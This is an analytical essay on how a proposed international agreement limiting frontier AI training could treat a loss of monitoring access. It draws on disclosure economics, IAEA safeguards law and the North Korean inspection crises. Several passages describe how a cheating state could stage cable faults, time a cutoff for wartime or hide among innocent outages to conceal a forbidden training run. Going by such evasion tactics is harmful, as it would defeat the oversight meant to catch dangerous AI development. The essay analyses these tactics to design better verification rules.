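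Gan also finds that detection need not be certain to deter. In the same example, a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, though a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That could be acceptable to a government that mainly wants to discourage breakouts, but not to one that regards a single success as a catastrophe. Gan assumes that every reported breakout is real, so the model leaves out the harm done by false alarms. A verifier facing an ambiguous loss of access would have a harder choice because it would have to consider that harm.

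M also depends on how likely a response is to work. If a breakout would do a hundred times the harm of a false alarm but an embargo would stop it only one time in ten, M for the embargo is ten times F and its threshold is about 9 per cent.

Engineers cannot supply F and M. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government chose its number by making a political judgement of how much doubt it could accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

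A deeper limitation of the formula is that it ignores the rival's strategy. A state considering cheating knows that others are watching and can choose when and how to go silent. Game theorists have studied such contests since the Cold War. In the inspection games that *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) surveys, both sides typically randomise, because an inspector who always reacted in the same way would be easy to exploit. The most developed theory of what to infer from deliberate silence comes from the economics of selling.

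### Why buyers assume the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant selling closed boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The merchant knows the number and may print it on the box, print something vaguer, or print nothing, but he may not lie. A merchant with 100 apples will print the number because it gets him the best price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a merchant with 99 labels his too, and so on down to the empty box. Sensible buyers therefore conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this process unravelling.

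In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

Applied to an AI agreement, the argument supports treating a refusal of access as close to an admission of a violation. A government whose data centres hold nothing forbidden gains by showing them. If all such governments do so, the only ones still refusing will be those in violation.

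Grossman and Milgrom state the conditions the argument depends on: disclosure costs nothing, buyers can check what is disclosed, and everybody knows that the seller has the information and can share it. Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the seller's claim "I have reported everything I know". Governments do not reliably meet any of these conditions. Admitting inspectors can expose military secrets. No government can prove that it has shown every data centre in the country, because it could leave a secret one off the list it gives inspectors. And a government whose cables an enemy has just cut may have no way to send information.

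### Hiding among those who cannot disclose

Milgrom suggested studying a salesman when the buyer cannot verify how much he knows. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up a version of that problem to explain why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without helping competitors. In his model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea further. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell ignorance from concealment, so they mark the price down only part of the way, and managers with bad news do better by staying quiet.

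The apple example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely, and that 1 per cent of merchants have a broken printer but cannot prove it. In equilibrium, buyers value an unlabelled box at about nine apples. Merchants with working printers and fewer than nine apples leave their boxes blank, and 90 per cent of blank boxes come from merchants who are hiding a low count. If 60 per cent of printers are broken instead, buyers value a blank box at about 44 apples, and fewer than a quarter of blank boxes are deliberate. Yet the share of merchants with working printers who leave their boxes blank rises from 9 per cent to 44 per cent.

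When access is often lost for innocent reasons, its loss is weaker evidence that a government is hiding something, and more governments are tempted to withhold access. For example, if war interrupts monitoring in most of the states it touches, a government with something mildly embarrassing in its data centres, which it would have shown in peacetime, can keep it hidden without drawing much suspicion.

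Dye's model also makes the verifier's task look easier than it is in one respect, because it assumes that chance alone decides who cannot disclose. A state that is cheating can wait for a war before it cuts access, which in the earlier example lowers the suspicion it faces from 62 per cent to 8. If cheaters understand this, the example's starting probabilities of cheating, 2 per cent in peacetime and 5 per cent in war, are wrong. Suppose that waiting lowers the peacetime figure to 0.5 per cent and raises the wartime one to 20. The probability of cheating after an interruption would then be about 29 per cent in peacetime and 28 per cent in war, and the verifier could no longer treat a wartime interruption as mostly harmless. An analyst who estimates the wartime probability from past wars, in which nobody was exploiting the rule, will set it too low.

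A state might also cause a loss of access itself and make it look like a fault. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) reviews economic research on senders who influence what evidence will exist. In an AI agreement, a state could stage a fire in a relay station or cut a cable and call it an accident. If the verifier excuses everything that looks like a fault, cheaters will stage faults. How hard faults are to imitate then matters more than how often real ones occur.

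Concealment works only while those who cannot disclose are unable to prove that they can't. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as what the models where unravelling fails have in common. A merchant who could show buyers his broken printer would have no reason to accept the price a guilty merchant gets, and each merchant who showed one would make the remaining blank boxes more suspect. This is another reason to give the verifier a right to visit a sensor that stops reporting, though that right is no help where fighting keeps technicians away.

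Evidence that turns up late can reveal that someone was withholding it. Jung and Kwon observed that managers sometimes break their silence after investors have learned bad news elsewhere, to show that things are not as bad as people fear, and so reveal that they had the information all along. Similarly, a government that blames a dead sensor for missing records, then produces them within hours of an alarming satellite photograph, reveals that it had them. Delay can also be a tactic. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), senders whose evidence carries a reliable date do best to delay releasing bad evidence, while those whose evidence is undated may hold back good evidence so that it looks fresh. Chip logs with trustworthy dates would stop a state from passing off an old, innocent record as a new one, but the state could still hand over a damaging record too late for anyone to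 act.

Heavier penalties for silence may not solve the problem. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a paradox that Dye published in 2017, in which making firms pay more for hiding bad news leads them to disclose less. The 2024 paper's own model has the opposite result, with larger damages leading firms to disclose sooner. One explanation for the paradox is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for the shares of a silent firm. This explanation probably does not carry over to sanctions, which rarely compensate the states that were deceived. But sanctions would also fall on states that were unable to keep the monitoring running.

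### Innocent reasons to refuse

The innocent parties considered so far have been unable to disclose, but many innocent governments could admit inspectors and would rather not. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) covers both cases by giving each sender a cost of disclosure that only the sender knows. A cost of zero for everybody produces Grossman's result, and a cost that is either zero or infinite produces Dye's. Between these extremes, a sender discloses when the gain in reputation outweighs the cost. A state with good news may then stay silent because its cost is high, while one with mildly bad news discloses because its cost is low.

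Bertomeu and colleagues assume an audience that sets a fair price and a sender who cares only about that price. Governments also care about voters, allies and their own generals, and a suspicious rival may respond with force instead of lowering a price. But the idea of a hidden cost fits governments well, because a refusal could have at least four quite different motives.

The most important reason a country might restrict access without cheating is fear of what else the inspectors will learn. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains that access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike in a later war. A monitor checking the size of a training run might find out how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support its armed forces and where the bottlenecks are. Even a record of when chips were out of service reveals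 how reliable the national computing base is. Scher and colleagues accept that their monitoring body should not see military secrets or users' data, and they consider gentler procedures for sensitive clusters, though other members might think these unfair.

Daley describes how this fear reinforces itself. A state that worries about spying supplies less data, so its rivals become less certain and ask for more access, which makes the state worry more. A refusal at a military data centre is therefore weaker evidence than a refusal at a commercial one. This is a problem because a military data centre would be a good place for a forbidden training run. War makes the fear of targeting more reasonable, which is part of why the example gives compliant states at war such a high chance of going silent.

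A government may also cut off access in protest at sanctions or an attack, as Iran did after the bombing of its nuclear sites in 2025. A cutoff that is easily reversed is one of the milder ways to protest. Or a government may cut off access so that it can trade its return for concessions. Other states will offer the most for access when they fear a breakout, so a government bargaining in this way has good reason to look as though it might be cheating, and other states cannot expect its behaviour to show whether it is.

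### Ambiguity as a deterrent

A state may also refuse inspections to hide that it is weak. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) analyse a small power that can invest in advanced weapons, with some chance of failure, and then decides whether to admit inspectors. A big power then decides whether to attack. Some possible leaders of the big power would always attack and some never would, but opportunists would attack only if the small power is unarmed. Inspections would show opportunists that an unarmed state is safe to attack, so it refuses them and relies on "deterrence by doubt". Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who kept up such doubts when Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction.

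In the model, a state that has weapons may not dare to show them to scare off the opportunists, because the big power also fears a reckless leader who would share weapons with terrorists, and might take a display of weapons as a sign of one. So there is a stable outcome in which armed and unarmed states both refuse every inspection. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is then exactly 1, and the big power learns nothing from it. In another stable outcome, only armed states admit inspectors, so a refusal proves that a state has no weapons. This is the reverse of Grossman's empty box, because the small power is hiding weakness from an attacker rather than poor quality from a customer.

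Insisting on full inspection can make matters worse. In the model, if weapons are so expensive that the small power would not arm even under full inspection, the usual view holds and the big power loses nothing by insisting on openness. Otherwise, the small power always tries to arm if inspections will always expose an unarmed state. If it can keep others guessing, it may not try, provided that weapons are still fairly expensive.

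Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspectors never make mistakes, that inspections cost very little and that the big power cannot promise to leave an unarmed country alone. The last assumption is plausible between hostile states, but other assumptions in the model fit an AI agreement badly. The small power has made no promise to admit inspectors and pays no penalty for refusing, whereas a member of an agreement would be breaking its word, which would itself be informative if most members kept theirs. The weapons in the model are also ready to use, whereas a half-finished training run protects nobody, and doubt about whether one is under way could provoke an attack to stop it. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge the same problem for unfinished weapons programmes.

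The United States and China are also more evenly matched than a big power and a small one, though related work suggests that equals have similar temptations. In the models of *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, two states that start with no secrets choose to keep each other uncertain about their strength, even though this sometimes leads to war. Patrick Hummel's *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (2015) considers a country with one enemy that would attack it if it were weak and another that would strike first if it were growing strong. Such a country may prefer to keep both uncertain about its strength. A middle-sized member of an AI agreement could be in that position, with a neighbour that would exploit its lack of advanced AI and a distant power that would bomb a secret project. It might shut out inspectors even while keeping to every limit in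 the agreement.

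## Legal rules under which being unable to verify is enough to act

Governments that comply with every limit sometimes shut inspectors out, so a refusal doesn't prove cheating. But if an agreement required proof before anyone could respond, it would protect the states that hid their violations best. The diplomats who wrote the rules for nuclear inspections faced this problem around 1970, and they allowed action when inspectors couldn't verify compliance. Their rule is the closest existing law comes to what an AI agreement would need.

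### Paragraph 19 of the nuclear model

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. These checks are called "safeguards". Each state signs a safeguards agreement that follows a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. Inspectors mainly look for "diversion", the use of nuclear material for weapons.

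Paragraph 19 of the model allows the Agency's 35-state Board of Governors to report a state to the UN Security Council if the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to find that the state diverted anything.

Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains where this wording came from. The Agency's records of the talks are unavailable, so he relies on a review that American participants produced in 1984 and the US government declassified in the 1990s. The Agency's founding statute already required the Board to report non-compliance, but the negotiators feared that inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion, because they were unlikely to find a bomb and more likely to find ambiguous signs of work on one. Paragraph 19 therefore lets the Board use its powers "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance".

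The negotiators made a similar allowance in paragraph 28, which defines the aim of safeguards as detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors who find that uranium is missing do not have to find out what happened to it. But Carlson does not think that ignorance alone justifies a finding of diversion. International fact-finding normally works on the balance of probabilities, so the Board would need evidence that diversion was more likely than not. By that standard, the interruption in the earlier peacetime example, with a 62 per cent chance of a breakout, would be enough for a finding against the state, while the wartime one, at 8 per cent, would fall far short.

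A finding that the Agency cannot verify is easier to reach. It does not require the state to have done anything wrong, because an IAEA guide applies paragraph 19 to cases where "technical or other circumstances" prevent verification. With a similar rule for AI, other governments could take up the case of a sensor that had stopped reporting before they knew who or what had caused it. It is less clear how suspicious the Board has to be. Carlson complains that the Agency has no accepted definition of either diversion or non-compliance.

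### Urgent demands and the right to reassure

Paragraph 18 lets the Board act faster. If the Board decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to take that action without delay. Under the model, most disputes go to three arbitrators, but the Board can make an urgent demand while a case is pending, so the state cannot gain time by starting one. The arbitrators have no power to review a paragraph 19 finding.

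In return, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer more before reporting it under paragraph 19. According to Carlson, the negotiators wanted to protect states from reports over trivial matters. This opportunity also makes a refusal more revealing, because a government with nothing to hide would normally accept. Carlson notes that a state's failure to do so gives the Board a further ground for action.

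He also argues that refusing to co-operate can be non-compliance without any finding about diversion. A state that blocks a special inspection or ignores an urgent demand stops the Agency from doing the work the agreement exists for. Lawyers call this a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. The Board does not have to decide whether the state is hiding diversion, which it may well be, because the refusal will probably prevent anyone from finding out. Carlson reserves the term "refusal" for states that make no good-faith effort to satisfy the Agency in some other way. By that definition, a government that closed a building because of a radiation leak and gave inspectors its camera recordings would not have refused.

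### How long the Board takes

When Carlson wrote, the Board had reported six states for non-compliance, including North Korea in 1993 after it refused a special inspection. The procedure can be slow. In the latest case, the Board began adopting resolutions on possible undeclared nuclear work in Iran in June 2020, but the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the Board made no formal finding of non-compliance for five years.

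The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a Board resolution of 12 June, found that Iran's failures to co-operate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It separately found, under paragraph 19, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board did not accuse Iran of diverting anything, and it postponed its report to the Security Council.

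A year later, inspectors still could not check Iran's enriched uranium, and the Board repeated the paragraph 19 finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. That resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), again postponed the report to the UN Security Council. The Board sent a report on 9 September 2026, with 23 members in favour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Escalates Iran Crisis, Refers Tehran to UN Security Council* (2026). The reason was Iran's failure to co-operate with the investigation, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

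Almost 15 months had passed since the two findings. Part of the delay was probably deliberate, since both resolutions supported a negotiated solution. Even so, it was much longer than the one month within which the Agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium. If an AI breakout took four months, a procedure this slow would finish too late to stop it.

The last step would also fail against the United States and China, the states that matter most for AI. The NPT requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, so it does not oblige either country to accept them. Both are also permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto any measure against itself.

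### A clause for emergencies

Paragraph 76(d) of the model deals with unusual circumstances in which a state has to limit access for an extended period. Carlson gives a major safety problem as an example. The state decides for itself whether its circumstances qualify, and it and the Agency must then promptly arrange another way for the Agency to do its job. The Director General reports each arrangement to the Board. As of June 2022, nobody had invoked the clause.

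It is unclear whether anyone has invoked 76(d) since, although the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 was an obvious occasion to do so. An Iranian official quoted by NEI Magazine said that the safeguards agreement made no provision for continuing after such an attack, but 76(d) seems broadly worded enough to cover one. That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on special inspection procedures, which is close to what the clause calls for. Iran declared those procedures terminated in November, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

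An AI agreement could improve on 76(d) by adding deadlines. A host government that declared an emergency might have 48 hours to propose a substitute for the lost access, such as switching off the affected chips while other states used satellites to check that the building was cooling down. This would give a compliant government a way to show good faith when inspectors could not come. If a government claimed an emergency and rejected every substitute, the others would have much better grounds for suspicion than the loss of access alone.

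### Refused inspections in chemical disarmament and in sport

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The host can protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment or limiting how many buildings inspectors may choose to enter. But it must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and if it gives them less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means.

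A country that turned away a challenge inspection would break the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention does not treat refusal as proof of chemical weapons. The inspectors report what they found and how far the country co-operated, and the Executive Council decides whether the country has violated the Convention. In grave cases, the Council can take the matter to the UN. Nobody knows how well this procedure would work, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

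Sport has a much harsher rule. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses to give a sample without "compelling justification" normally receives a four-year ban, the same as for deliberate doping. If the ban for refusing were shorter, doped athletes would have a reason to refuse. Athletes also have little room to argue about procedure on the spot. In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang disputed the credentials of the officials who came to test him, and a member of his entourage smashed a container that held his blood samples. Sports arbitrators held that he should have left the samples intact and raised his objections later. After a rehearing, his ban was four years and three months.

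The Code is more lenient about absences that could be accidents. Leading athletes have to tell the authorities where testers can find them, and an athlete commits an offence only after three missed tests or faulty declarations within 12 months. An AI agreement could similarly excuse an isolated sensor failure but investigate a site that had three in a year.

The rule on refusal is harder to apply to AI agreements. An athlete who refuses a test is punished for their own decision. When inspectors are refused entry to a site, a general or a site manager may have made the decision, and sanctions would fall mostly on people who had no part in it. Governments also more often have a compelling justification for refusing, because a tour of a data centre reveals far more than a blood sample.

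Sports authorities also control entry to competitions, which athletes want, and nobody has comparable leverage over a great power. An athlete who retires to avoid a test is no longer a problem for the sport, but a state that left an AI agreement to avoid inspections would become more dangerous.

### Who could order an inspection under the AI draft

On paper, the draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors much faster access than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours after the agreement's Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, and officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

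Scher and colleagues say they modelled challenge inspections on the Convention, but their draft reverses its decision rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas the draft would require every Council member to agree before an AI inspection could proceed. If the draft also copied the Convention's ban on voting by the accuser and the accused, any inspection that one member of a two-member Council requested of the other would go ahead, because nobody could vote against it.

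A member can raise a concern directly with the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but 10,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in 2.3 days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, but each of these steps also needs consensus.

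One clause closely resembles paragraph 19. If the coalition's technical body decides it cannot get enough assurance about what a set of AI chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. Nobody has to show that the owner broke the training limit or caused the gap in monitoring. The rule works well when monitoring is lost without explanation, because it removes most of the danger while the investigation continues, though customers who depend on those chips would lose their services. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the two countries with the most chips could cancel any order to switch off their own.

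By contrast, a member can take what the draft calls "protective actions" without anyone's permission. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The member must have credible evidence that another state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. It should act only as a last resort and, except in emergencies, try measures such as sanctions first. It must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action.

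Losing access would not by itself justify a strike under these terms. The draft's list of articles whose breach can justify protective action omits the one on challenge inspections. It includes the article on routine monitoring of data centres, but a member would still need evidence that the work there was aimed at superintelligence, which might be hard to get once the inspectors had gone.

A superpower suspected of a violation could therefore veto an inspection, an order to switch off its chips or a Council call for sanctions, but not a military strike. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they use force, but concede that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A government also has little reason to wait for a ruling that it knows its rival can veto.

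### Leaving the agreement

A state can also end access lawfully by withdrawing. The draft allows withdrawal if extraordinary events have put a country's supreme interests at risk, the wording used in earlier arms treaties. The country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its larger AI clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable, while the other parties supervise. Protective actions remain possible after it has left.

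A state planning a breakout would be more likely to announce its withdrawal and keep its chips than to dismantle its data centres first, and the other states would notice within weeks that nobody was removing the chips. Scher and colleagues also describe stronger barriers to withdrawal, which they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or they could put important data centres in third countries that would confiscate them if the owner withdrew.

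Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a withdrawal notice period of only four months. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up with the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. Scher and colleagues worry more about the departing state, and a long notice period gives the remaining members more time to prepare.

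A notice period helps the remaining members only if monitoring continues until the period ends. States also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate. An agreement could avoid part of this dispute by stating that inspectors and sensors stay until the last day of the notice period, whatever reason the departing state gives.

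### Three rules for an unexplained silence

Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s stops transmitting. The host blames a broken cable, and nobody else can tell whether that is true. The agreement might treat the loss of access as proof of a violation, as grounds to presume one until the host shows otherwise, or as a separate procedural breach that implies nothing about training. Baker and colleagues mention the last two as possibilities.

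If loss of access counts as proof, the other members can respond that same night. But they will often be wrong. On the invented figures used earlier, 98 of every 258 peacetime losses would come from compliant states, and in war 12 compliant states would lose access for every one that was breaking out. A hostile third country could get an innocent state condemned by cutting its cable. The host would also have little reason to help investigators, since nothing they found could change the verdict.

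A presumption gives the host good reason to help. The host can show the others the damaged cable, admit their technicians and hand over the chips' logs far more easily than outsiders can find the evidence themselves. Carlson thinks the Agency should treat undeclared nuclear material in the same way, by initially suspecting that it is part of a weapons effort and leaving the state to dispel that suspicion. States can do so. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008 had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities, and the Board took the breaches very seriously but did not find either country in non-compliance. Carlson attributes their failures partly to poor training and weak regulation.

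Members would have to write the presumption into the agreement, because general international law would not provide it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of those waters did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. The Court did allow Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, because Britain could not investigate there itself.

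A presumption determines which side loses when there is too little evidence to settle the question. If a fire destroyed both the relay and the logs, a compliant host could not clear itself and would fare as badly as under a rule of proof. Negotiators could reduce this danger by applying the presumption only once a gap in monitoring has lasted long enough to hide a forbidden activity. For the 10,000 H100s, that would be 2.3 days for a new training run. Further training of an older model has a lower cap, so the limit there would be less than six hours. The agreement would have to add separate gaps together, or a cheating state could spread one run over several short ones.

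Treating the loss of access as a separate breach avoids guessing about what the chips did. But it gives the other members nothing to act on at first, because a host whose cable broke by accident has not refused access. General international law also excuses a state that cannot meet an obligation because of a force beyond its control. The agreement therefore needs duties that begin when monitoring fails, whatever the cause. The host might have to report the fault within six hours, admit a technician within two days, and switch off the chips if monitoring was still down after a week. Other members could see whether the host had met these deadlines even if they never learned why monitoring failed.

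The hardest part is setting the penalty. If the penalty for refusing a technician is lighter than the penalty for a forbidden training run, a cheating state will refuse, just as a doped athlete would refuse a drug test. If the two penalties are equal, a government that refuses in order to protect military secrets will be punished as heavily as a real cheat. Calling the refusal a material breach creates another problem. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend its obligations. A dispute about one technician's visit could then give every other member a legal excuse to resume training. The Convention lets a treaty set its own consequences for a breach, so negotiators could rule this out.

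The table shows how the three rules would treat the same silence, depending on what had really happened.

| What really happened | Loss of access as proof | Rebuttable presumption | Separate breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cable failed, and the host admits technicians the next day | The host is wrongly condemned | The host clears itself | No breach |
| The cable failed, but fighting keeps technicians away | The host is wrongly condemned | The host is wrongly condemned unless the deadline stops running | No breach if the host switches the chips off |
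| The host cut the cable and admits nobody | Others can act at once | Others can act when the deadline passes | The host pays only for refusing |
| The host cut the cable, trained a forbidden model, then staged a fault and admitted technicians | Others can act at once | The host may clear itself | The host may escape altogether |

Only the rule of proof reliably catches a state that stages a fault, but it also finds against every state whose cable really breaks. It would be better to apply the separate duties first, and the presumption only to a host that could have met them and did not. A host in a war zone could still meet the duty to switch off its chips.

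Paragraph 19 requires less evidence than any of these rules because it depends on what the inspectors are unable to verify, not on what the state has done. The Board would first have to give the host every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. It could then report the host to the Security Council and, where applicable, take other steps such as curtailing the Agency's assistance. Those steps would do limited harm if the cable really did break, but they would be much too weak if it did not. A legal finding may still have some influence on a country that nobody can force to comply. Finke assumes that great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations. A finding would damage a state's reputation most if it came from a body whose decisions that state could not veto.

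## What followed when states shut inspectors out

The IAEA's Board used paragraph 19 against North Korea in 1993, when inspectors could not verify what had happened to its plutonium. Thirteen years later, North Korea exploded a nuclear bomb. In Iraq, obstruction and missing records helped persuade the US and British governments that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons. They invaded, but Iraq had no stockpiles of either. Russia stopped American inspections of its long-range nuclear forces in 2022 but apparently stayed close to the agreed limits.

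### North Korea, 1993: a building with a hidden floor

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not let inspectors start work under it until May 1992. It told them it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, at its nuclear centre in Nyongbyon. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the leftover waste. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the two did not match each other, and neither matched what North Korea had said about the fuel. North Korea had probably extracted more plutonium on other occasions without declaring it. The Agency could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes several kilograms.

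Any undeclared extraction would have left waste, so the inspectors looked for where North Korea stored it. In September 1992 they briefly visited what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it also had an underground floor, which nobody had shown them. On 9 February 1993 the Agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of that building and of a second site near a known waste store.

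North Korea replied that both sites were military and that the Agency had relied on information from a third party. Blix answered that he had no interest in the army's affairs and would discuss ways to protect them, but that being military did not exempt a site from inspection. On 10 March North Korea raised a new objection, to a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces. Two days later it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

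On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that no plutonium had gone to weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council. On 11 May, according to a United Nations account, the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to meet its obligations. It imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect.

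Military secrecy was an unconvincing reason for refusal here, though it is one of the most common innocent ones. The inspectors already had physical evidence that the declaration was false, and Blix had asked only for samples from two places. Under an AI agreement, a host's refusal to open one hall of a data centre on military grounds would likewise be a stronger warning sign if the centre's electricity use had already failed to match its declared jobs.

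Nobody has established how much plutonium North Korea was hiding in 1993. The IAEA was never able to verify the country's original declaration, and ten years later still no public proof supported the widespread belief that North Korea had enough for one or two bombs.

### North Korea, 2002: nineteen days in December

Inspectors still lacked full access after North Korea suspended its withdrawal. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading its reactor without letting inspectors make the measurements that would have revealed the fuel's history, and the United States considered bombing the site. That October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its reactors, fuel factory and plutonium extraction plant in return for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bombs. Inspectors stayed in Nyongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze.

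In October 2002 the US government announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is the other way to make material for a bomb. North Korea denied making the admission. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil deliveries.

The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records the next few weeks. On 12 December North Korea wrote that it would restart its nuclear plants to generate electricity and asked the Agency to remove its seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, replied the same day that the seals and cameras had to stay for now and proposed a meeting of experts. On 21 December North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the cameras. The next day they did the same at a pond that held more than 8,000 used fuel rods, and by 24 December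 they had reached the fuel factory and the extraction plant. The government ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. The last two were due to leave on 31 December, nineteen days after the first letter.

North Korea really was short of electricity, but the reactor it planned to restart could generate only about five megawatts, and the extraction plant generated none. In its letter, North Korea justified preparing the extraction plant as a step towards storing waste from power stations that were still unfinished.

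The Agency accepted that the reactor would restart and sent North Korea a list of the seals and cameras that the ordinary safeguards agreement would still require. North Korea ignored the list, although a government that only wanted electricity, as North Korea claimed, would have lost nothing by leaving that equipment in place.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. In its statement, published in English by the state news agency KCNA as *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the government denied any intention of producing nuclear weapons. It blamed American hostility and offered to prove its innocence through separate checks by the United States, if the Americans first dropped their threats.

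Other governments disagreed about what the expulsion meant. Alexander Losyukov, a Russian deputy foreign minister who had visited Pyongyang in January, said that North Korea had no nuclear programme and that the real problem was energy, in an interview collected in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). In April 2003, Du Preez and Potter could not tell whether North Korea was trying to get more from a new deal, as it had in 1994, or had decided that it needed bombs to deter an American attack (*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, 2003). Both could have been true, since a government can start building a weapon and also offer to give up the programme in exchange for a deal.

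The Agency's Board reported the case to the Security Council on 12 February by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council discussed it behind closed doors on 9 April, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern", according to UN News' *Security Council holds talks on DPR of Korea nuclear issue*. RFE/RL (2003) reported that China and Russia opposed even a formal statement of criticism because they feared it would escalate the crisis. Du Preez and Potter add that North Korea had threatened to treat sanctions as a declaration of war and had a large artillery force aimed at Seoul. The United States was also three weeks into its invasion of Iraq.

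Six countries, including North Korea, began talks that August. In October North Korea announced that it had finished extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods by the end of June. In February 2005 it declared that it had nuclear weapons. The IAEA could not check either claim, because it had been unable to draw any conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities since its inspectors left, according to its *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement* (2005).

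North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The explosion was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT, which is small for a nuclear weapon, but air samples contained radioactive debris, according to the *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006). Five days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1718* (2006) imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea carry out no more tests and take back its withdrawal from the NPT.

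North Korea tested a nuclear weapon 45 months after the inspectors left. If its account is right, the best opportunity to intervene lasted only about the first six months, while the plutonium was still in spent fuel rods in a known cooling pond. After that, the plutonium could have been almost anywhere in the country. An AI breakout would reach the same point when somebody copied a finished model out of a known data centre.

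The warning was therefore correct, and other governments had time to act on it. But they had not agreed on a response beforehand, and the powers needed to carry one out disagreed about whether pressure would help. No one can know whether early sanctions would have prevented the bomb or started a war.

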